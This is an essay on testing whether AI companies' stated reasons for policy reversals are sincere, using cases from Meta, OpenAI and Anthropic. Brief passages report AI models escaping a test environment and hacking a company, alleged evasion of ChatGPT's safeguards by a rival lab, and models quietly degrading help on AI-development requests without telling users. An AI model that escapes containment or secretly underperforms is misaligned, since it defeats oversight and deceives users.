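It did so in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a model that outsiders could not download. Kahn reports that it scored 89.5% on a test of PhD-level science, a few points behind its main rivals, but beat them on a difficult health test. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought Meta more likely kept the model closed because it did not want to share its design while trying to catch up. In July Meta began selling access to version 1.1. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $4.25 per million that the model writes. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported that the model still trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding measure.

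In August Zuckerberg changed direction again, writing in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that Meta would resume some open releases now that its new AI lab was "up and running". The company released a small open model that day, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported its promise to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed 66 days later. Meta fulfilled both the hope it expressed in April and the promise it made in August. Because Meta controlled the outcome, these successes show that it kept its word rather than that it could predict events. The new license also limits commercial use.

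If Meta had closed its models because of danger, it should have explained in 2026 why the danger had become manageable. It did so only in part, by giving Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reporting that the model met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. But Zuckerberg's main argument in August was that spreading powerful AI widely makes it safe, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) connects the return to openness with competition from China. Having a new lab "up and running" is also unrelated to danger.

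Zuckerberg has also drawn opposite conclusions from the same premise. In 2024 he argued that Meta lost little by giving a model away because competition was so intense. In his 2026 essay he wrote that AI is probably the most competitive industry in history, and that for this reason "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was right to expect competition, but if a two-month lead is worth that much, giving a model away can be expensive. He did not mention his 2024 forecasts in the essay.

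A change in strategy explains this record best. Openness suited Meta when it expected to lead with free models, but less so once it was behind and had something to sell. Zuckerberg had explicitly argued from Meta's interests in 2024, so the company's later move away from openness does not show that his original case was a pretext. The safety concern he raised in 2025 looks weaker, because Meta's later decisions followed its competitive position more closely than any reported change in the danger.

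His claim that openness is safer cannot be scored, because he named no measure or date. He was more specific about biological weapons, writing in August that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". But he did not specify how many examples there would have to be, or how harmful they would have to be.

### Excuses and lucky guesses

Experts often keep their beliefs after a forecast fails. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Those who had been wrong often said that they were just early, that the event had nearly happened, that an unforeseeable shock had changed the outcome, or that their mistake was better than the opposite one. Tetlock had asked some of the experts beforehand how much each possible outcome should change their minds. When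 the outcome went against them, they typically changed their minds less than they had said they should.

AI companies can use all of these defenses. Sutskever could say he was early, and Meta could point out that Muse Spark came within five percentage points of the leader on the science test. OpenAI could argue that holding back a harmless GPT-2 was a better mistake than releasing a dangerous one. Any of these defenses might be true. One can check whether a company that says its failed predictions nearly came true also admits that some of its correct ones nearly failed.

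A company can also score poorly because its announcements overstate its leaders' confidence. If Larch's leaders privately give a claim a 60% chance of being true and the announcement says "will", the outsider scores the claim as if they had given it 95%. The resulting penalty reflects both the exaggeration and any error in what the leaders believed.

Successful predictions are weak evidence of sincerity, because a communications team looking for a cover story will choose a plausible one, and plausible claims often come true. If, for example, 70% of the predictions implied by sincere reasons came true, and 60% of those implied by pretexts, each successful prediction would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in favor of sincerity. Five independent successes would only about double the odds.

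Whether a company checked its predictions is often better evidence that it believed its stated reason than whether the predictions came true. If half of the companies that believed their reason would publish a dated review of it, and a tenth of those using a pretext would, then a published review has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of belief. OpenAI's review of GPT-2 and Anthropic's review of its own policy's results both count as evidence of this kind. But a company can choose to review only the claims it expects to be confirmed, so an outsider should write down the predictions before reading the company's account of them.

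## Whether a principle is invoked only when it helps

Companies also defend their positions with principles, which, unlike predictions, can't be tested by whether they come true. But a company that holds a principle for its own sake should bring it up even when it goes against the company's interests. Suppose Larch justifies its defense contract by saying that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armies use AI. A year later, an elected government proposes to ban one of Larch's military products. If Larch believes its principle, it should at least admit that the decision is the government's to make.

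### Harder questions for unwelcome evidence

People can apply a principle selectively without noticing. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez pretended to test participants for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip of paper and watched for it to turn green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed color, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited a lot longer before accepting it, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

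Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, until they reached a firm conclusion. The information on the cards was strongly unfavorable. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something better, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

A 1998 follow-up by Ditto and colleagues is closer to how companies use principles. The researchers told all participants that they had tested positive for an invented enzyme. Participants who thought the enzyme was harmful largely dismissed the result if they were told the test had a 10% false-positive rate, and gave it only somewhat more credit if they were told the rate was 0.05%. Those who thought the enzyme was good for them trusted the test at either error rate, as Molden and Higgins report in *Motivated Thinking*. Everyone presumably agreed that unreliable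 tests deserve less trust, but only participants with a motive to doubt the result applied that principle.

One objection is that healthy people expect good results, so it is reasonable for them to check a bad one more carefully. Molden and Higgins accept that expectations play a role in self-serving judgments but cite evidence that motives do too. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than light consumers by an article linking caffeine to serious disease. When the article described only mild health problems, the difference disappeared.

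This kind of skepticism takes effort, and people become much less critical of unwelcome evidence when experimenters distract them. A company can pay lawyers and policy staff to make that effort, so it will usually find a respectable principle for opposing a bill it dislikes, and its staff may sincerely believe in that principle.

### Listing the occasions

To run the test, an outsider copies the principle from the company's statement, along with any limits the company put on it. The outsider then lists every occasion when the principle applies, including those when the company said nothing, because companies seldom argue against their own principles and can instead leave them unmentioned. Finally, the outsider sorts the occasions by whether invoking the principle would have helped or hurt the company at the time.

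Suppose the list for Larch has ten occasions.

| Effect of invoking the principle | Larch invoked it | Larch did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped Larch | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hurt Larch | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

There are 210 ways to choose six occasions out of ten, and only five of them include all five occasions on which the principle helped. If Larch had spoken up without regard to its interests, it would have produced this pattern about 2.4% of the time (5/210). This calculation is a one-sided Fisher exact test.

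The 2.4% shows only that coincidence is a poor explanation. It is not the probability that Larch is sincere, and the occasions may still differ in a way that justifies treating them differently. If they don't, the principle probably did not drive Larch's decisions, but the pattern would still fit either motivated reasoning or pretext.

### OpenAI and federal rules

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that rules for such models must be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because they affect national security and competitiveness. OpenAI accepted a role for states on issues such as hiring bias and deepfakes. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI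 says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did object to state agencies handling chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that was also an objection to who would regulate.

OpenAI's principle that regulation should be federal is easy to apply to a state bill, because it gives the company a reason to refuse new duties. It is harder to follow in Washington, where a company that wants federal regulation should accept duties. The table lists the main occasions on which OpenAI took a recorded position.

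| Date | Occasion | Effect of invoking the principle | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senate hearing on AI | Hurt | Invoked it: Sam Altman suggested federal licenses |
| August 2024 | SB 1047 | Helped | Invoked it |
| March 2025 | State laws, in a White House consultation | Helped | Invoked it: asked for relief from them |
| March 2025 | Federal duties, in the same consultation | Hurt | Did not: proposed a voluntary partnership |
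| August 2025 | State safety rules, while California considered a new bill, SB 53 | Helped | Invoked it: asked California to accept compliance with federal or European standards |
| 2026 | Illinois bill requiring independent audits | Helped | Did not: endorsed the bill |
| August 2026 | Extending SB 53, by then law, to models still in training | Helped | Did not: asked California to do it |
| September 2026 | Federal safety rules | Hurt | Invoked it: asked Congress to make them mandatory |

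OpenAI invoked the principle on three of the five occasions when it helped and two of the three when it hurt. Chance would produce a pattern at least this self-serving 82% of the time, so the full list shows no sign of selective use. But OpenAI behaved very differently in 2026 than it had before.

The consultation of March 2025 is the strongest evidence against OpenAI. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Congress had passed almost no AI legislation, as Insurance Journal (2025) noted. If OpenAI cared about who regulated AI, and not just about avoiding regulation, this was the time to ask for binding federal rules. Instead it asked for a "voluntary partnership" with the government and protection from "overly burdensome state laws", according to Fortune (2025). Axios (2025) described a wider shift among the top AI companies, from asking for regulation to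 talking about growth and beating China. Endorsing three federal bills in its 2024 letter had also required little sacrifice from OpenAI, since by the company's own description the bills supported a federal AI safety institute, access to research resources, and education.

In 2026 OpenAI stopped using the principle to resist state laws. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reports that the company endorsed the Illinois bill, which pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic. In July two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI then asked California to close the gap. In September Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked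 Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

OpenAI's best reply is that it always preferred federal rules but accepts state ones until Congress acts. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later adopt nationally. He also admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supported, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider. Other circumstances had changed too, since the executive order was still in force and Congress was considering several bills when OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

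This reply explains 2026 fairly well, but not March 2025. There were fewer federal rules then than in 2024, so a company that accepts state laws only when the federal government does nothing should have become more willing to accept them. Instead, OpenAI asked for protection from state laws.

A change of strategy could also explain OpenAI's position in 2026. Politico describes the state campaign as a backup plan that OpenAI adopted when the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing, and says the aim was laws "the industry can live with". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. However, Lehane proposed that the duties apply to a handful of well-resourced labs, including OpenAI, and not to startups, which counts against regulatory capture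 as the motive.

The table omits a draft bill that two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released in June 2026, because it would both help and hurt OpenAI. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called many of the bill's provisions "worthy of support". We can't tell from his praise which half OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's response to a bill with strict federal duties and no limit on state laws would be more informative.

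OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also helped fund a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It campaigns for a national framework that would override state rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Brockman's donations are not company statements, but he helps run the company. Stan argues that all these positions are compatible if OpenAI's real aim is to help write the rules, wherever they are written.

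On this evidence, OpenAI used its principle selectively in 2025 but not in 2026. It deserves credit for the later record, but one year is too short to show that it will keep making requests that go against its interests once Congress has a strict bill ready to pass.

### OpenAI and training data

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models, so OpenAI was objecting to DeepSeek doing it without permission.

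OpenAI first made this accusation in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Two months later, it asked the White House to protect its own ability to train on copyrighted work. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* describes how the company spoke of a "freedom to learn" and relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's consent. OpenAI has made the same fair-use defense in court against authors and newspapers.

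An outsider can ask which principle would justify OpenAI's complaint, and whether OpenAI's own conduct violates that principle. Counting occasions doesn't help here, because with only one of each kind, chance alone would produce the suspicious pattern half the time.

| Possible principle | Does it condemn what OpenAI says DeepSeek did? | Does it condemn OpenAI's training on copyrighted work? |
|---|---|---|
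| Nobody should train on other people's work without permission | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody should use costly work for free to compete with those who made it | Yes | Yes, where the model competes with authors or publishers |
| Nobody should get training data by evading access controls | Yes | Only where OpenAI did this |

OpenAI's best reply depends on the principle about access controls. It told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's restrictions. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) adds that they allegedly used third-party routers, and that DeepSeek relied on unauthorized resellers. Reading a public web page doesn't require getting around restrictions like these. OpenAI also raised the concern that DeepSeek may have tried to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, a safety issue with no parallel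 in a dispute over novels.

That is a real difference, and it justifies much of the complaint. But OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, even if they pay and evade nothing, so OpenAI objects to the use as well as the evasion. The accusation of free-riding is also close to what authors say about OpenAI.

OpenAI's own record on access is mixed. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the company had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training, although some employees thought this might break YouTube's rules. Since August 2023 OpenAI has let websites block the program that collects its training data, but it had already trained GPT-4 by then.

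Anthropic does no better on this test. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Yet Anthropic also defends training on copyrighted books as fair use. In 2025 a judge ruled that the training was fair use but found that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Neither company can consistently object to others learning from its work without permission, though both can still object to fraud.

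### How the list can create the pattern

Analysts have preferences too, and a critic of OpenAI may keep checking cases until one makes the company look bad. MacCoun (1998) reviews research on how far social scientists, and those who use their work, break the norm of putting personal biases aside.

Suppose a company faced 20 occasions, ten on which its principle helped it and ten on which the principle hurt it, and invoked the principle on five of each. The company showed no favoritism. But a critic could cite only the five helpful occasions when it invoked the principle and the five harmful ones when it didn't. Chance would produce that pattern only 0.4% of the time, so the company would look hypocritical. A defender could cite the other ten occasions to suggest that the company invokes its principle only when doing so hurts it.

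The best protection is to decide which occasions to include before checking what the company did. Fortune cites a count of 741 AI bills pending in the states in March 2025, and no company could comment on them all. A reasonable rule might cover state bills that passed at least one chamber and every federal bill that would place duties on frontier developers. The table of OpenAI's positions doesn't meet this standard because it includes only occasions when the company took a recorded position. A full list would include the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025 to require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing. If OpenAI said nothing about that bill, its silence would count against the company.

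Someone who hasn't seen the company's responses should then classify each occasion as helpful or harmful to the company, because changing even one classification can affect the result. If one of Larch's five helpful occasions had really been harmful, chance would produce the pattern 7.1% of the time, not 2.4%. Repeated statements in one campaign should count once. Making the same list for a rival is also useful, much as courts in discrimination cases compare how an employer treated similar workers.

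The company should get a chance to explain why two occasions differ, and a distinction is more believable if the company drew it before needing it. In January 2026, OpenAI and a child safety group backed a California ballot measure on children's use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). The measure doesn't belong on the list, though a critic might call it a breach of OpenAI's federal principle, because in 2024 OpenAI had argued only that regulating frontier models should be left to Washington. OpenAI's exception for state safety laws until Congress acts has weaker support, because OpenAI did not mention it in 2024, when it would have required the company to accept SB 1047.

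## Whether the change was announced or made silently

If a company changes a published rule without announcing it, critics can't examine its reasons unless somebody notices the edit. The company may have kept quiet because it expected its reasons to hold up poorly under criticism, or because the staff who made the edit thought it was minor.

Economists have a stronger version of this argument. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Suppose the quality of companies' reasons for their reversals is spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 100 (excellent). If the public assumed that silent companies had average reasons, every company above 50 would explain itself. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would explain themselves too, and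 so on until only the worst stayed silent.

Companies can't prove how good their reasons are, so the argument applies only loosely to them. It also requires the public to know that there is a change to explain. If nobody notices that Larch has deleted its promise not to sell to armed forces, its reputation won't suffer.

Once someone finds the deletion, Larch's silence is evidence that it expected its reasons to fare badly. Suppose 60% of companies with that expectation would delete such a promise without notice, as would 20% of companies happy to defend their reasons, perhaps through carelessness. The likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise the probability that Larch had that expectation from 50% to 75%. But a company that expects criticism isn't necessarily insincere, since Larch's leaders might believe their reasons and still fear bad press.

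### Finding an edit

An outsider can find and check an edit in five steps.

1. Collect dated copies of the page. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores copies of many public pages. The edit happened between the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new.
2. Compare the copies line by line with a program that marks what the company added, removed or changed. A sentence that has only moved will look like a deletion, so search for it elsewhere on the company's site.
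3. Name something that the old text forbade or required and the new text doesn't. If there is nothing to name, the edit is probably cosmetic.
4. Read the company's changelog (its list of past edits) and its announcements from the same days, and check whether they mention that difference.
5. Ask the company about it, and record when and how it answers.

Some companies keep old versions of their policies online. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, remains available with a note that a newer version has replaced it. An independent copy is safer, because a company controls its own archive. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) stores each copy with its time of capture and a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the copy.

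The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Its discoveries are useful leads, but the group wants stricter rules, so outsiders should check its interpretations against the policies' text.

Much of what trackers find is trivial. Between July 6 and September 10, 2026, ConductAtlas logged at least seven changes that involved only formatting or links on the page where OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework. Several consisted partly of a "Loading" message appearing or disappearing, probably because the tracker sometimes copied the page before it finished loading. The page has only eight or nine sentences, so a tracker that watches it could miss a change to the framework itself. In July ConductAtlas also found 251 altered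 sentences in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, with no apparent change to the findings.

Comparing versions of a policy can't reveal a change in how a company applies it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, and did not have to edit its Preparedness Framework to do so. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

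Researchers can sometimes detect unannounced policy changes from the models' behavior. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tracked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to see which of more than 400 social issues they refused to discuss. Shifts in the refusals revealed policy changes, including some that the companies had not announced. This method can detect changes to rules about what a model may say, but not changes to a promise to pause training.

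### Four grades of notice

Companies give varying degrees of notice when they change a policy. OpenAI gave full notice in April 2025, when its post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the new version and explained its purpose. At the other extreme, a company changes the text without announcing it.

| Grade | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full announcement | The new text, the main changes and the reasons | OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
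| Changelog entry | A date and a brief description, for those who look | OpenAI's rewritten usage policies, January 2024 |
| Notice after a question | An explanation, once somebody else has found the edit | Anthropic's deleted White House commitments, March 2025 |
| No notice | Only the new text | OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filing for 2024 |

Many notices fall between these grades. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a new usage policy that would take effect on September 15, but summarized only "some of the changes". Google published its reasons on the day it removed its weapons pledge, but did not mention the pledge. An outsider should therefore check whether an announcement mentions the most important deletion and, if it doesn't, treat it as no better than a changelog entry.

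The word "quietly" in news coverage is a poor guide to whether a company announced a change. In July 2026 WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". But Anthropic had published a justification that February when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

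A full announcement of a change mainly gives outsiders a stated reason, with a date, that they can test in other ways. It does not show that the reason is a good one, since motivated reasoners gladly explain themselves and a company may publicize a change for the attention.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day OpenAI replaced the page with a version that prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion two days later. Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder confirm the change.

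OpenAI disclosed the edit, but only in general terms. *OpenAI’s policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* reports that OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it had updated the page "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The entry gave readers no reason to check the rules on military work. In *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, Palazzolo writes that the change could open a lucrative defense market to OpenAI and went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept's article.

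OpenAI expanded its explanation after the reporter asked. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its story on January 16, Felix said OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA, and that it had not been clear whether the old rule on "military" use allowed this.

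Readability may well explain most of the rewrite, which changed much else on the page, but it does not explain why OpenAI deleted the ban on "military" use. Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use, so the new text was less clear than the old on this question. The second explanation is more believable. The old ban could easily have covered harmless software for a Pentagon agency, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing a motive that its critics would dislike.

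However, OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of military AI, told The Intercept that the new wording seemed to leave room for supporting military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. The evidence best fits a strategic change. OpenAI loosened its rule to allow some defense work it wanted to do, but gave that reason only after a reporter found the deletion.

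### Anthropic's White House commitments

In early March 2025, The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed commitments from its Transparency Hub, the section of its website about its safety practices. Anthropic and other companies had made these commitments at the Biden White House in July 2023. They included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, so Anthropic may have had a political incentive to drop the commitments.

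Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly that this "isn't a change in substance", that the company still followed the commitments, and that it was working on a fix. An archived copy of the page offers some support, because it lists the 2023 commitments fourth among eight sets. The copy is dated November 19, 2024, but at least part of the text must be later, because it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic (2026) says it launched in February 2025. The copy could come from the few weeks before Anthropic removed the commitments or from after it restored them, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic made the fix.

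The page still listed the Biden White House's separate commitments on sexual abuse images, which would be odd if Anthropic were trying to erase its ties to the previous administration. The change was probably a careless edit rather than a reversal. Anthropic still deserves some blame for giving no notice until an outsider complained. It now posts archived copies of the page for each half-year, which makes such edits easier to check.

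### Two discoveries in 2026

In February 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, reported in an article republished by Claims Journal (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024, which had been public since November 2025. The earlier wording described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the new wording was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

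A comparison of the filings from 2016 to 2024, summarized by Rosa Del Mar (2026), shows that OpenAI added "safely" only in 2022, although Fortune (2026) reported that every previous filing had contained the word. OpenAI had also used nearly the same wording as the new statement in its public charter since 2018, so the removal of "safely" is very weak evidence that it came to care less about safety. The removal of the phrase about financial return means more, because OpenAI was turning its business into a for-profit company at the time. But OpenAI had publicly announced that restructuring, and the filing only brought the text into line with it.

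The other discovery was of a public notice that was hard to find. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the long safety report on its Claude Fable and Mythos models that they would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that, after an outcry, the company told *Wired* it would make these safeguards visible and apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

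Anthropic could have had a sincere reason to hide the safeguards, since people can more easily get around a restriction they can see. But that would not justify leaving researchers to find the practice deep in a technical document. Its apology was unusually direct, though it came after the outcry had given Anthropic a reason to back down whether or not it had changed its mind.

### When the law requires notice

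Since January 1, 2026, California has required some of this disclosure by law. SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) as companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

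California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, but it doesn't define "material", so the company makes the first judgment about whether an edit counts. The company can wait up to 30 days to publish the change, and it doesn't have to list what it deleted or keep the old version online. The law also sets no standard for a good justification. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went further than the law by including a changelog in its template framework for complying with SB 53 and Europe's code of practice (METR, 2025).

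Companies can also choose which document the duty covers. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept the Preparedness Framework separate. If the duty covers only the new frameworks, either company could weaken its better-known policy without having to justify the change to California. A regulator might object that the law defines a framework broadly enough to include both of a company's documents.

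No clear example of a justification published under this rule had emerged by early December 2026. The rule would not have required one for the cosmetic edits that ConductAtlas found on OpenAI's page.

An announcement is weaker evidence of sincerity when the law requires it. The guesses used for Larch assume that, without such a law, 80% of companies happy to defend their reasons would announce a change, as would 40% of those that expected their reasons to fare badly. An announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the first group. If the law raised these figures to 99% and 95%, the ratio would fall to about 1.04. Silence would become stronger evidence against a company, with a ratio of 5 in favor of the second group, because the company would have to break the law to stay silent.

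The content of the justification could still be informative. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so it would seldom apply to leaders who had sincerely persuaded themselves of a plausible reason.

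## Whether the conditions for changing course were stated in advance

Even if a law makes a company justify a change within 30 days, the company can choose its reason after deciding what to do. Outsiders can learn more if the company said beforehand what would make it change course, because it then chose what would count as a reason before anyone knew whether that reason would arise or suit the company.

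### Choosing the reason first

Suppose Larch wrote in its first year that it would drop its ban on military sales if a United Nations inquiry confirmed that a hostile state had used AI to choose targets in combat. Years later the defense ministry offers Larch a contract, and there is a 10% chance that such a finding exists by then. If Larch is following its condition, it will drop the ban only if the finding exists, but if it just wants the money, it will drop the ban either way.

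An outsider who starts with even odds and learns only that Larch dropped the ban should think it ten times as likely that Larch did so for the money as that it did so because its condition was met. If the outsider then learns that the finding exists, a likelihood ratio of 10 in the other direction returns the odds to even. If there is no finding, the condition can't explain the change. If Larch turns down the contract because there is no finding, that is good evidence that it takes its condition seriously.

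Now suppose Larch published no condition. It can search all the news for a respectable reason to change course, and will find one perhaps 95% of the time. The reason then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05, so the odds remain close to ten to one that money was the motive.

A condition is less useful if the same event, such as a war, tends to both meet the condition and create the incentive. If the finding existed in half the cases where the ministry offered a contract, the ratio would be 2, not 10. Larch also deserves little credit for a condition it wrote when it already expected the contract.

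Scientists preregister studies for the same reason. They publish their hypothesis and main measure before collecting data, so that they can't later pick whichever measure gives a good result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began registering them publicly, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, two did. Other practices changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

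Registration helps only if somebody compares the plan with the result. Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that in 58 of them, researchers had left out measures they had promised to report or added new ones without saying so.

### Making an exception expensive

An escape clause is a condition that releases a company from a commitment. Such clauses can be sensible, because a promise with no exceptions may do harm in an emergency. But it is hard to write one that a company will use in an emergency and not whenever it is tempted to break the commitment.

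Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) examines how a government can commit to a policy and still respond to severe shocks. Governments promise low inflation and are then tempted to allow more of it to boost employment. They can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation, but that person may respond too little to a severe shock. In Lohmann's model, the best arrangement lets the government overrule the banker, with a penalty for doing so that is not prohibitive. The government then leaves the banker alone in ordinary times, and after a severe shock the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

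Suppose Larch must pay $50 million to charity if it breaks its promise. It would keep the promise if breaking it were worth $20 million, and break it in an emergency where keeping it would cost $500 million. Without the penalty, Larch would break the promise in both cases.

A damaging admission can also be evidence that a company's change of view is sincere. In its 2023 template for AI companies' safety policies, METR advised that a developer using an escape clause should state that its scaling (training ever more powerful models) is no longer safe. A company that sincerely believes it must keep going because its rivals are reckless can admit this, even though it will hurt, while a company that only wants to keep up with its rivals would much rather tell customers that its models are as safe as ever.

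### What a condition needs

An informative condition meets four requirements:

- Outsiders can observe whether it has occurred.
- It is specific enough that two strangers would agree on whether it has occurred.
- Someone who doesn't benefit from the answer decides.
- The company cites the condition by name when it acts, and shows that it was met.

The conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published all leave the decision to the company.

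| Text | What has to happen | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival comes close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps the rival |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | An "extreme emergency" | May loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments |
| The same policy, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
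| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025: rivals | Another developer has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, within three limits |
| The same framework: its own models | A model reaches the "Critical" level | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

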